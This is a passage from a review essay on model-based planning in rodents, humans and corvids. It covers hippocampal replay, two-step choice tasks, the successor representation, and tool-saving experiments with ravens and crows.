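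When Pereira and colleagues fitted the model to the mice's real choices, path distance had a much larger weight than straight-line distance, though both weights were above zero. The influence of path distance grew as the mice got to know a layout, but the influence of straight-line distance showed no clear change. The mice also strongly avoided U-turns.

The researchers did not fit a model-free learner, but they give reasons to doubt that one could explain the mice's behavior. A learner with one value for each place would fail, because the best step depends on the goal. A learner with a separate value for every combination of place and goal could succeed, but it would learn more slowly than the mice did, because there are 1,260 combinations (36 × 35) and each tower was the goal only about once in 36 trials. This argument is persuasive, although the first-day scores are averages over a whole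 session, so they include whatever the mice learned during it. The mice might also have seen some of the nearby walkways, which would have reduced how much they had to remember.

Pereira and colleagues changed the whole layout between phases rather than closing a single path in a maze the mice knew, so their study doesn't repeat Tolman's detour test. They suggest adding or removing one walkway per session in future work. Their fitted model uses the true path distances, so we can't tell from it how a mouse finds the shortest path. The mouse might get those distances by simulating routes, storing distances between places or using something like Martinet's spreading signal. The researchers accept that their results are consistent with model-based choice but don't settle the mechanism.

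### Reading a position from place cells

Most research on that mechanism starts with the hippocampus. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some of its neurons fire mainly when a rat is in a particular spot. If researchers record many of these *place cells* while a rat explores, they can measure how fast each one fires at each place, and later work backwards from the firing to a place. A common method gives each place x a score:

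score(x) = P(x) × Π fᵢ(x)^nᵢ × e^(−τ Σ fᵢ(x))

Here fᵢ(x) is the usual firing rate of neuron i at place x, nᵢ is the number of times it fired in the time window, and τ is the length of that window. P(x) is how likely place x was before counting the spikes. Π means the terms for all the neurons are multiplied together. Dividing each place's score by the total for all places gives its probability.

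For example, suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second in the left arm of a maze and twice a second in the right arm, and another does the opposite. In a tenth of a second, the first fires twice and the second doesn't fire. The last term is the same for both arms, so the ratio of the left arm's score to the right arm's is 20² to 2², or 100 to 1. If the arms were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the left arm is about 99%.

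The rat may be standing at the junction when this happens, not in either arm. The calculation always gives a most likely place, even when the firing is noise, so researchers check whether successive estimates form a more orderly path than they would if the spikes were shuffled.

### Sequences that run ahead

In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish decoded such paths while rats paused at a choice point. The decoded position moved ahead of the animal down one arm, then down the other. Rats at a choice point often look back and forth between the options, a behaviour called *vicarious trial and error*. It is common when a rat knows the maze but hasn't decided what to do there. It fades as the route becomes routine and returns when the rewards change, which is when planning would be most useful.

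The sweeps follow one path at a time, as a search through possible journeys might, whereas Martinet's signal spreads along every path at once. Rats don't always have to pause for a sweep to occur. Kenneth Kay and colleagues found in 2020 that as rats ran towards a fork, their place cells could alternate between representing one arm and the other, switching within a fraction of a second.

Place cells also fire in sequence during short bursts of activity called *sharp-wave ripples*, which occur when a rat stops or sleeps. These sequences are known as *replay*, because many of them repeat a path the rat has taken, but much faster. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded them in 2013 in an open arena with 36 wells. Each rat alternated between searching for food at an unpredictable well and returning to a "home" well that stayed fixed during a session. Before the rat set off for home, the sequences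 tended to run from where it stood to the home well, and they predicted the path it then took. This happened even when the rat had not yet travelled home from that starting point in the session, so the sequences were not just repeats of earlier trips.

In a 2021 study by Anna Gillespie and colleagues, rats had to discover which arm of a maze currently held a reward and remember it until the reward moved. Replay before a choice favoured places where the rat had found rewards before and places it had not visited recently, and did not reflect the arm the rat was about to enter. The researchers concluded that replay helps to store memories and does not directly guide the next choice.

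These results may both be right. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had to find a path across open ground, but Gillespie's had to remember only one arm, so they may have had little to plan. Replay could also be planning done in advance, as Kuperwajs and colleagues suggest for people, in which case it wouldn't have to match the next choice. But such a theory can fit nearly any pattern of replay unless it specifies in advance which paths should appear. *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task* notes that researchers have linked hippocampal activity to an animal's past route, its future route and its intended destination. Without other evidence, a decoded path could therefore be a memory or a plan.

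Other theories rely less on sequences. Pereira and colleagues cite a 2025 theory of prefrontal cortex by Kristopher Jensen and colleagues as one of several in which a network uses interactions among its neurons to infer a future path. They also cite a 2026 review by Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw to support the idea that planning consists of several mechanisms that use different kinds of model. If so, a rat could sometimes plan without a sweep, and an experimenter who found no sweep could not conclude that the rat was acting from habit.

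### Disabling the hippocampus

Damage to the hippocampus makes it harder for rats to take detours, but not impossible. According to *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, only one known study had tested this in rats. Gordon Winocur and colleagues let rats learn an environment, damaged the hippocampus two weeks later, and then put barriers in the way. Healthy rats readily switched to the next best route, but rats with hippocampal damage did not, and some of their errors lasted for many days. They still moved purposefully towards the goal, and did much better than rats that first saw the environment after the damage. Other parts of the brain must therefore have kept some usable knowledge of the environment.

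In 2017 Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody temporarily switched off the hippocampus in rats doing a task adapted from research on people. A rat first chose one of two ports. Each choice usually led to a different port in a second pair, but sometimes led to the other choice's usual port, and the second port might then give water. If a rat finds water after one of these unusual outcomes, a planner should switch to the other first choice, which is more likely to lead back to the port that gave water. A simple cached-value learner tends to repeat the first choice it made before finding water.

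The rats mostly behaved like planners. When researchers used a drug to silence the upper part of the hippocampus, the rats' choices looked less like planning, but other influences, such as a tendency to repeat choices, remained. So the drug specifically weakened the influence of the rats' knowledge about where choices lead.

The result still doesn't show what the silenced neurons represented, or whether the rats needed them to simulate outcomes or to learn from the last trial. Pereira and colleagues also worry that, because tasks of this kind require so much training, animals may learn to recognise a few recurring situations and form a habit for each. Three of their colleagues found signs of this strategy in mice.

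Disrupting ripples has more specific effects. In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues detected ripples as rats learned a W-shaped track and interrupted the ripples with brief electrical pulses. The rats had trouble choosing the correct outer arm when it depended on which one they had just visited, but they learned to return to the centre arm normally. So ripples contribute to some decisions based on memory. But the pulses interrupted ripples regardless of which path the place cells were replaying, so the experiment can't show that a rat chooses an arm because replay has just represented it.

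### Which of the five conditions rodents meet

Recordings support correspondence well. Pereira and colleagues note that the area where a place cell fires usually stops at a barrier, so the hippocampus reflects which places connect as well as how far apart they are. In 2022 John Widloski and David Foster moved the barriers in an arena and found that the replayed paths changed to go around them.

Behaviour is stronger evidence than decoded hippocampal activity that a rat represents the consequences of its actions. A rat that stops pressing a lever for a spoiled pellet must have a link from the lever to that pellet, and a rat that skips Path 2 must know something about where that path leads. A decoded sweep down the left arm might represent what would follow a left turn, but it could also be a memory of that arm.

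In 2023, Chongxi Lai, Albert Lee and colleagues showed that rats can meet the requirement of offline use. They connected a rat's hippocampus to a virtual arena, so that the place its neurons represented controlled what happened in the arena. The rats learned to move themselves or an object to a goal by activating the representation of the goal's location, without walking there. This shows more control than replay during a pause does, but the rats were given the goal and didn't have to use the activity to decide between options.

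In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues came close to demonstrating causal use in mice running along a virtual corridor. When they used light to activate place cells that normally fired near the reward, the mice licked as if they had reached it. The mice therefore used what those cells represented to guide their behavior, but the cells represented the animal's present location rather than the outcome of an action.

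Of the five, comparison has the least certain neural evidence. Sweeps down both arms provide the information for a comparison, and recordings from the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, show signals consistent with evaluation while rats look back and forth. But a rat could represent both arms and still choose by cached value. An experimenter could test this by interrupting only the sweeps down the arm with more food. If the rat then turned into the other arm more often, and interrupting only the sweeps down that other arm had the opposite effect, this would be strong evidence that the rat was choosing between the predicted outcomes.

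## Humans in two-step choices: planning and the strategies that imitate it

Miller, Botvinick and Brody's rats mostly behaved like planners in a task adapted from one designed for people. People can learn the rules from instructions, so they need far less training than rats. People's choices look partly like planning and partly like habit. But some strategies that don't involve looking ahead produce the same choices as planning, so psychologists have had to devise further tests.

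### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, asked 17 people to play 201 rounds of a game for money. Each round had two steps:

1. The player chose between two boxes labelled with Tibetan characters. Call them A and B. Box A led to a pair of pink boxes 70% of the time and to a pair of, say, blue boxes 30% of the time. For box B, the percentages were the other way round.
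2. The player chose one box from the pair that appeared, and either won money or didn't.

The chance of winning from each pink or blue box drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so players had to keep learning. The experimenters told players that the first boxes usually led to different pairs and that this would not change, but players had to find out which box usually led to which pair.

Suppose a player chooses A, gets the blue pair through a rare transition, and wins. As in the rats' version, a model-free learner tends to repeat A, whereas a planner switches to B, which is more likely to lead to the blue pair.

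To put numbers on this, treat each pair as a single option worth 0.5, and let a win move a value halfway to 1. Blue is then worth 0.75, and the planner calculates:

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The model-free learner raises its cached value for A to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5. The same reasoning covers the other three things that can happen after a choice of A:

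| After choosing A | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition (pink), win | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Common transition (pink), no win | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Rare transition (blue), win | Repeats A | Switches to B |
| Rare transition (blue), no win | Switches to B | Repeats A |

The players did some of both. They repeated a first choice more often after a win, as a model-free learner would, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. The first effect was clear in 14 of the 17 players, the second in 10, and both in 7. Players also tended to repeat their previous choice whatever had happened.

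Daw and colleagues then fitted a model in which the value of each first box is a weighted average:

value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the players fell between 0.29 and 0.59. With the numbers above, a player with the median w values A more highly than B by 0.19 after a win that followed a common transition, and by 0.11 after a win that followed a rare one. Such a player would usually repeat A in both cases, but less often after the rare transition.

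Daw and colleagues scanned the players' brains and looked at the ventral striatum, a region whose activity follows the difference between the reward a person expected and the reward they received. This signal reflected both model-free and model-based values, although most theories had assigned it to the model-free system alone. It reflected model-based values more strongly in players whose choices did so too. One explanation they offer is that a planner's predictions help train the model-free system's cached values.

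### Choosing like a planner without looking ahead

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) programmed simulated players that produce the planner's pattern without working out where A and B lead. Their simulations mostly used a simpler version of the task that might suit animals. It has only one pink box and one blue box, and common transitions happen 80% of the time. One box gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the boxes swap these probabilities every 50 rounds.

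One of these players uses a strategy called *reward-as-cue*. It treats the end of the last round as a signal for what to do next, much as a rat can learn to press a lever when a light is on. There are four possible signals, and by trial and error the player learns a response to each:

- After a win at pink, choose A.
- After a win at blue, choose B.
- After no win at pink, choose B.
- After no win at blue, choose A.

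Suppose this player chooses A, lands on blue and wins. Under its second rule, it then chooses B, as a planner would. The other three rules also match the planner's column in the table. The rules work because a win at pink is a sign that pink is currently the good box. If both boxes were equally likely to be good beforehand, the win raises the chance that pink is good to 80%, and choosing A will then win about 61% of the time, against 39% for B. The player has learned that A tends to win after a win at pink, but it doesn't calculate these chances and has no record that A usually leads to pink.

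Reward-as-cue is fairly easy to detect because it uses only the last round, whereas a planner's estimates also depend on earlier ones. A more elaborate strategy, *latent-state*, removes this difference. The player assumes that either pink or blue is the good box at any time, and updates the probability of each after every round. If the player starts at 50% and wins at pink, the probability that pink is good rises to 80%. A second win at pink raises it to 94%, and a failure at pink after that brings it back to 80%. (The player also allows for a small chance that the boxes have just changed places.) The player then applies a fixed rule of choosing A if pink is probably good and B if blue is.

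The latent-state player won about as often as the planner, and its choices looked very similar. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models to their choices, but they had 10 sessions of 10,000 rounds for each simulated player. Even an ordinary model-free learner can look like a planner in the simpler task if researchers check only whether it repeats its last choice. When the learner already strongly prefers the better first box, it tends to choose it again. Choosing that box also makes common wins and rare losses more frequent, and a planner would repeat its choice after either result. Researchers can correct for this by including in the analysis whether each choice was the better one.

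The latent-state player has a model of something, since it keeps track of a fact about the world that it cannot see. But its model doesn't represent what would follow from choosing A or B, so it fails the condition of consequence content. The person or process that set up its fixed rule had already worked out those consequences.

Akam and colleagues doubt that such strategies explain most of the results from people. Players usually complete only about 200 rounds, which is little time to discover these regularities, and they know how the game works from the start. With a lot of extra training, however, people may replace planning with something like the latent-state strategy. A demanding second task normally makes their choices look less model-based, but after such training it no longer does.

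Occasionally reversing the transitions helps separate the strategies. If A starts leading mostly to blue, the rule "after a win at pink, choose A" becomes wrong, but a planner that notices the change can plan with the new transitions. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a later version of the task with such reversals.

Kuperwajs and colleagues note that apparently model-free choices may also come from planning with wrong assumptions about the task. A player who thinks the transitions keep changing might take one rare transition as a sign that A now leads to blue. After winning there, she would plan to return and choose A again. Akam and colleagues simulated a planner that revises its transition estimates too quickly, and its choices depended more on winning alone. So we shouldn't read the median weight of 39% as the share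 of people's choices that involve planning.

People also have little reason to plan in the original task. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the best planner won on 55.7% of rounds and the best simple model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. People who seldom plan in this task may be saving effort without winning less often.

### The successor representation

The successor representation, the stored summary of which states usually follow a given state, also produces the planner's pattern in the two-step task. It can do so because the transitions there stay fixed and only the rewards change. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the formula, which goes back to Peter Dayan. Leaving out the actions, it is

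V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the number of times the learner expects to visit state s′ after starting from state s, with later visits counting for less. R(s′) is the reward in s′. To find the value of s, the learner multiplies M(s, s′) by R(s′) for every state s′ and adds the results, without tracing any route.

In the maze with two corridors, suppose A leads to a white room with 4 pellets and B leads to a black room with 6. The learner's summary for A is one visit to the white room and none to the black room, and for B it is the reverse, so the corridors are worth 4 and 6. If the animal is carried into the black room and finds it empty, R for that room falls to 0. The value of B then falls to 0 as well, and the animal chooses A on its next trip, as a planner would.

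Next, the experimenter puts the 6 pellets back and swaps the rooms, so that corridor A leads to the black room and corridor B to the white one. The experimenter then carries the animal to the far end of each corridor and lets it walk through the door. The animal learns what is behind each door, but it hasn't entered either corridor from the junction since the swap. A planner already knows that corridor A leads to its far end. It combines this with the new fact that the far end leads to the black room, and chooses A. An animal that relies on the successor representation still predicts the white room after corridor A and the black room after corridor B, so it chooses B.

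| What the animal has just found | Cached values | Successor representation | Step-by-step planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The black room is empty | B | A | A |
| The rooms have been swapped | B | B | A |

Further trips down B would only gradually correct the summary for that corridor. The stored value would fall towards 4 but not below the 4 still stored for A, so an animal that never tried A again might not discover its mistake.

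In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested whether people make this kind of mistake. In their first experiment, 58 people each played 20 games. In each game, they learned two sequences of three pictures that ended in different rewards. They then saw the sequences again, starting from the middle pictures. In eight games, the rewards at the two ends were swapped. In another eight, each middle picture now led to the other sequence's ending, and in the last four nothing changed. Both kinds of change reversed which *first* picture was better. The players then rated which first picture they preferred.

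A pure planner should adjust equally well to changed rewards and changed connections. So should any mixture of planning and cached values, because cached values don't respond to either change. People adjusted their ratings more when the rewards had changed than when the connections had (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). But they still adjusted far more to changed connections than in the games where nothing had changed (t(57) = 9.05), and a pure successor representation could not have done this. They also took longest to answer after the connections had changed, as we might expect if they then had to work out the consequences step by step.

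A second experiment addressed the possibility that people are simply worse at learning connections than at learning rewards. The 88 people who remained after exclusions moved a character through the rooms of a castle, choosing a door in the first room and another in the second. The odds of changing their first choice were about 45% as high after the connections changed as after a reward changed.

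In another condition, only a reward changed, but by enough to make a different door in the second room the best one. Players had no new connection to learn. A successor representation still would not help, because its old summary predicted the ending they used to choose. The odds of changing the first choice were again only about half of those after an ordinary reward change, so difficulty with learning connections can't be the whole explanation.

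The best-fitting account combined a successor representation with step-by-step planning. Momennejad and colleagues also consider a version in which people update the successor representation during rest by replaying or simulating sequences, and their experiments could not rule this out. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) write in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that much evidence suggests people and animals use successor representations, but that nobody yet knows how they acquire them.

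Someone who chooses with a successor representation is still closer to a planner than to someone acting from habit, because she can compare what each action leads to before she acts. But her predictions of what each action leads to are cached, so they may be out of date even when she knows every fact needed to correct them.

### How many steps ahead people look

The two-step task can't show whether people plan further ahead, because it has only two steps. Researchers can test this with a version of 4-in-a-row played on a 4-by-9 board. In 2023 Bas van Opheusden and colleagues reported that stronger players of this game plan further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on mobile phones.

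Researchers can't directly observe how far a player looks ahead, so they inferred it from a computer model that chooses moves by search. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a closely related model. The model grows a tree of continuations much as MuZero's search does, but on each repetition it adds every legal move from the chosen position and estimates how good each resulting position is.

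In the original model, a parameter controls when the search stops. Researchers adjust this parameter and others until the model's choices match a person's as closely as possible, then measure how deep the fitted search goes. For experienced players, the fitted search averaged 636 repetitions, which corresponds to looking about five moves ahead. A search with a fixed chance of stopping after each repetition would average that many if the chance were about 0.16%.

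We can't conclude that a player considers 636 positions, because someone better at judging positions at a glance could choose the same moves with less search. The estimated depth therefore depends on how accurately the model represents the player's judgment. Van Opheusden and colleagues checked the model against response times and eye movements as well as moves, which makes it less likely that the depth only compensates for some other error. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* addresses the same problem by training neural networks on a very large number of human moves to estimate how well any model could predict them, and so how much the search model still leaves out.

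Some puzzles reveal planning depth more directly because a shallow search fails. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people traced a path with a finger on their phones, collecting every gem on a grid without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solves some of the puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, where the player has to consider up to eight gems at once. The paper illustrates this with one participant's solution to a puzzle that requires planning five gems ahead. A single solution could be luck, but if a player regularly solved such puzzles without false starts, habit would be an unlikely explanation, since each layout is new.

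People's mistakes also give evidence about how they plan. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a task in which each move brought a gain or a loss, and the best route began with a large loss. The results suggested that people consider several branches but drop unpromising ones early, which could make them miss a route whose rewards come later.

When people stop searching, they still need some estimate of what lies beyond the last step. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, develop the idea that they use cached values for this, a scheme called *plan-until-habit*. After two simulated steps, the value of a course of action is

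V = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × V_cached

Here r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards, γ is the discount on later rewards, and V_cached is the stored value of the state where the simulation ends. If γ is 0.9, the stored value has a weight of 0.81 after two steps and 0.59 after five. Searching further makes the choice depend less on habits that may be wrong, but it takes longer.

Sezener and colleagues propose that people extend a branch of the search only while the expected improvement in their choice outweighs the time it takes. This could explain why people plan less deeply under time pressure and why planning gives way to habit with practice. Practice makes cached values more reliable, so further search is less likely to change the decision. The proposal also suggests another interpretation of mixed behaviour, in which a single choice depends on simulation for its first steps and on habit for the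 rest.

### Whether planning has to be conscious

The experiments described so far measure choices and don't settle whether planning must be conscious. That question matters to a dispute about why conscious vision evolved. Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel argue that conscious vision arises too slowly to guide fast movements, and that its function is to support model-based planning. They link its origin to the move from water to land, where animals could see much further and had more time to consider what to do.

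Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn, in *Perceptual consciousness probably did not evolve for model-based planning*, object to one part of this theory. They interpret Fleming and Michel as claiming that conscious perception helps unconscious planning, and they reply that unconscious model-based planning probably doesn't exist. Fleming and Michel would then have to say that conscious perception serves either conscious planning or something else, and Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn argue for the second option. The first would keep much of the theory, but it would explain conscious perception by its usefulness to conscious planning, and the origin of conscious planning would still need explaining.

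Their premise is hard to test because someone who chooses well without noticing that she has looked ahead may have planned unconsciously, or she may have used a successor representation or a latent-state strategy. The effect of a demanding second task fits their view, since it suggests that model-based choice needs some of the same limited resources as deliberate thought, but a process can use those resources without being conscious.

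Brain recordings provide some counterevidence. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, researchers have decoded fast sequences of states from people's brains, at 40 to 200 milliseconds per state, and linked them to planning. They also describe a slower process, at about 800 milliseconds per state, which is probably closer to the conscious experience of planning. If people use the fast sequences to compare actions, some planning is probably unconscious. But like the sweeps in a rat's hippocampus, the fast sequences might be memories or follow from a choice already made. Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn's premise remains plausible but unproven.

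### When it pays to see far and plan

The evolutionary part of Fleming and Michel's theory requires planning to have become more useful on land. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, estimate that the move to land let vertebrates see about 100 times as far. They tested whether planning became more useful by simulating a prey animal that crosses a grid to reach safety while a predator chases it.

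The planning prey searches a tree of its own possible moves and the predator's responses, using the same kind of search as MuZero. It has a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chooses its moves. It considers at most 5,000 states before each move. With four possible directions, that is enough to look about six moves ahead, but the shortest route to safety takes 14. The habit-driven prey picks one of the routes on which planning prey have survived, favouring those that have worked best, and follows it to the end whatever the predator does.

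In open surroundings meant to resemble mid-water, extra planning helped more when the prey could see further. But habit did about as well as planning at every visual range, because the successful routes were so alike, often keeping to the edges. On land, where obstacles can hide both predator and prey, planning clearly beat habit only with an intermediate amount of clutter, as in a savanna with open patches and clumps of vegetation. The best route there depended on what the predator did. With few obstacles or very many, the successful routes were again much alike, and habit was enough.

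Mugan and MacIver conclude that the combination of seeing further and living among scattered cover favoured planning, but their comparison probably exaggerates planning's advantage. A reactive animal needn't commit to a whole route, since a policy can give a different response for each position of the predator. A prey animal that simply ran behind the nearest bush whenever the predator came into view might do much better than one following a fixed path. The simulated planner also faces no penalty for the time it spends thinking, although a real one could be caught while it deliberates.

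Even with a fairer rival strategy, the simulations could show only when planning is useful. They would fit Fleming and Michel's theory if conscious vision helps animals plan. But the simulated prey plans by tree search, and its success doesn't depend on whether such a search would be conscious in a real animal.

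## Ravens that save tools: foresight or learned value

Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey looks about six moves ahead, but people also prepare for things that are hours or days away. To find out whether other animals do so, researchers often use a *spoon test*. *El futuro como tarea* (Corda and Zapata, 2026) traces the name to the psychologist Endel Tulving, who took it from an Estonian children's story. In the story, a girl dreams that she can't eat the cake at a party because she has no spoon, so the next night she goes to bed holding one. In the test, an animal chooses among several objects, only one of which will get it a reward later, in another place. Ravens do this well, but it isn't clear that they work out what the object will lead to. They may have come to like the object because it led to food before.

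### Saving a stone or a bottle cap

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five hand-raised adult ravens, four in each of two tasks. In the tool task, a raven had to put a stone into an apparatus to get food. In the bartering task, it had to give a person a bottle cap as a token. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen wild ones barter, so a built-in skill is unlikely to explain success at either task.

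Before the tests, the ravens had five trials to learn how the stone worked and 35 trials of exchanging the token. They also found out that the objects that would later serve as distractors were useless. The first tool trial then went as follows:

1. The raven saw food in the apparatus but had no stone. The researchers took the apparatus away while the bird watched.
2. An hour later, in a different place, they offered it a tray with the stone and three distractors, and it could take one object.
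3. After another 15 minutes they set up the apparatus again. The raven could get the food if it had kept the stone.

Later trials skipped the first step. In the bartering task, a person who wanted the token replaced the apparatus, and someone who had never bartered with the raven offered it three trays in a row.

In Experiment 2, the ravens had to wait 17 hours overnight. Experiment 3 returned to a 15-minute wait but added a small piece of food to the tray, so a bird that took the stone or token gave up something it could eat at once. Experiment 4 kept the small piece of food and removed the wait. The bird walked past the apparatus or the person on its way to the tray, and it could immediately use whatever it chose.

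| Experiment | Wait | Small reward on tray | Ravens chose the stone | Ravens chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 (89%) | 143 of 144 (99%) |
| 2 | 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 (94%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 (74%) | 41 of 56 (73%) |
| 4 | None | Yes | 42 of 42 (100%) | 56 of 56 (100%) |

Chance would be 25% in the first two experiments and 20% in the others. When the tray held the small reward but no stone or token, every raven took the reward every time. The birds also had to hold on to what they chose. In experiment 1 they used 43 of the 50 stones they took and exchanged 111 of the 143 tokens. (One female worked out how to open the apparatus without a stone, so the researchers left her out of the later tool tests.)

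Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that ravens plan about as well as apes do, and that they can plan for things unrelated to storing food.

### The objection and the reply

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected in 2017 that the ravens' choices might have a simpler explanation. Taylor and Suddendorf later worked with researchers from the other side of the dispute on an experiment with crows. Their joint paper, *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020), restates the objection that an animal may choose the right object because it values that object more now, without imagining any later use. The ravens also needed the same object on every trial of a task, so they never had to consider which problem was coming.

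Osvath and Kabadayi's reply, *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018), defines flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in tasks the animal is not naturally disposed to do. This definition doesn't mention an internal model or any other mechanism.

Their original paper had already given two arguments against learned value. First, in all eight trials where a raven faced a task for the first time (some birds did both tasks), it took the right object, and in six it then used it. Second, if the stone and token were attractive in themselves, the birds should have chosen them equally often in experiments 3 and 4, but they chose them about 74% of the time with a wait and every time without one.

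### How a stone acquires value

Lind (2018) tested the simpler explanation in a simulation, described in *What can associative learning do for planning?* His model relies on *conditioned reinforcement*, in which something that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. For example, an animal that has often heard a click just before getting food will learn to do things that produce only the click.

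The model stores two kinds of number. One, v, is the value of doing a particular thing in a particular situation, such as picking up a stone on seeing it. The other, w, is the value of the situation itself. After an animal in situation S does B and ends up in situation S′, both numbers change:

change in v(S, B) = α × [ u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B) ]

change in w(S) = α × [ u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S) ]

Here u is the inborn value of a situation, which is high for food and zero for a stone, and α is the learning rate. Lind set α to 0.2, the value of the good food to 6 and the starting value of every action to 1. Suppose the stone and the apparatus are worth nothing at first, and leave out the small cost that Lind gives each action. Training then goes like this:

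- On the first trial, the raven picks up the stone and comes to the apparatus, which is worth nothing yet, so the value of picking up the stone drops to 0.8. The raven uses the stone and gets food. The apparatus is now worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.
- On the second trial, picking up the stone leads to something worth 1.2, so the value of picking it up rises to 0.88. The stone itself is now worth 0.24, and the apparatus rises to 2.16.
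- After eight trials, which is the least training Lind counts once he includes an earlier step, the apparatus is worth about 5, the stone about 3, and picking up the stone about 3.1.

Five unrewarded experiences with a distractor reduce the value of picking it up from 1 to 0.33. When the simulated raven first sees the tray, the stone has a value of 3.1 and each distractor 0.33. Lind converts these values into probabilities with the same exponential formula that Pereira and colleagues used for their mice, and the simulated raven takes the stone about 85% of the time. With 35 training trials, the same calculation gives about 99% for the token. The real ravens chose the stone 89% of the time in experiment 1 and the token 99% of the time.

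The simulated raven never represents the apparatus coming back. The 3.1 is a cached value, and it would be the same whether the stone had earned meat from an apparatus or egg from a person, provided the two foods were worth the same. During training, value passes backwards from the food to the apparatus and then to the stone. The raven needs only the stone's value to choose, and it has learned that value before the first trial, so the model predicts correct choices on that trial.

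Lind ran the whole procedure with 500 simulated birds. With the token, their choices were close to the ravens', except that the ravens dropped further in experiment 3, from 99% to 73%. With the stone, the simulated birds did somewhat worse than the ravens but showed the same pattern, doing well in experiment 1, worse in experiment 3 and almost perfectly in experiment 4.

The model can also explain the effect of waiting. In the first three experiments, picking up the stone at the tray led only to a delay, and food came only when the bird picked it up again later. Half of the pickups therefore went unrewarded, which kept the action's value down. In experiment 4, every pickup could lead straight to food. That experiment also came last, after many rewarded trials that would have raised the action's value. So a bird's choices can vary with the delay even if it doesn't represent how long it must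 wait for the reward.

A simpler learning model, with v but not w, fails completely because picking up the stone never leads directly to food. Picking it up therefore never gains value, and the simulated birds increasingly take the small reward. A researcher who considered only this kind of learning would wrongly conclude that associative learning can't explain the results.

Lind also applied the model to a 2006 study of bonobos and orangutans by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call. With the same settings, the model correctly predicted that the apes would do worse than the ravens, who had trained more and had learned that the distractors were useless. The fit was worst for a control in which apes got a reward for bringing the tool back but didn't have to use it. Two apes brought back the right tool in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than in the simulation.

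Lind concludes only that associative learning can't be ruled out, which seems right. He had to guess how much more the ravens liked the better food, since nobody had measured it. He also assumed that the animals already knew how to hold objects and where things were, so the simulation doesn't explain why a raven keeps a stone for 17 hours. But corvids habitually store food, and a raven might also store other objects it values.

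Evidence from children supports the objection. Corda and Zapata describe a 2018 experiment in which Kirsten Dickerson and colleagues taught children aged three to seven to use two sticker machines, each of which took a different colour of token. The researchers took one machine away and told the children they would return to the other. In another room, after an unrelated task, the children chose from three tokens, one for each machine and one that was unfamiliar. Only 14 of 44 four-year-olds chose the token for the remaining machine, about as many as expected by chance, compared with 39 of 61 five-year-olds and 36 of 47 seven-year-olds. The younger children might well have passed an ordinary spoon test, in which only one object has ever been useful.

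### Jays that store breakfast

One way to rule out learned value is to test animals where it favours the wrong choice. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues reported that western scrub jays preferred to store food in places where they had learned to expect none the next morning. A place that regularly provides breakfast should become attractive through conditioned reinforcement, so a bird guided only by learned value might store its food there instead. The jays also took account of which type of food they would need in a place. In related experiments, scrub jays and Eurasian jays stored food for a future hunger that differed from what they wanted at the time.

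These results could also come from an evolved rule such as "store food where you have gone hungry", since jays depend on stored food. A bird with this rule would prepare for tomorrow without predicting anything about it. Kabadayi and Osvath chose tools and bartering partly to avoid this problem, so the jay and raven experiments have opposite weaknesses. Lind's model doesn't cover food storing because it leaves out hunger and other motivational states, though he thinks they could be added. The jays' behaviour may also not be very general. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, notes that Canada jays did not show the same preference and that some results of this kind have failed to replicate.

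### Crows that choose between useful tools

Boeckle and colleagues took another approach, making several tools valuable and changing which one the animal would need. They taught New Caledonian crows to use a stick to get food from a tube, a stone to collapse a platform, and a hook to operate a dispenser. The crows then learned a sequence of events with the tube:

1. A crow saw the baited tube for one minute and then moved to the next compartment, where it couldn't see the tube.
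2. Five minutes later, it chose one item from a box containing the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball and a small piece of apple.
3. Ten minutes later, it could return to the tube with whatever it had chosen.

In the first step of the test, each crow saw either the platform or the dispenser. It had never gone through the sequence with either one, and it had most recently used the stick to get food this way. If the crows had followed a fixed value for each tool, they should have kept choosing the stick.

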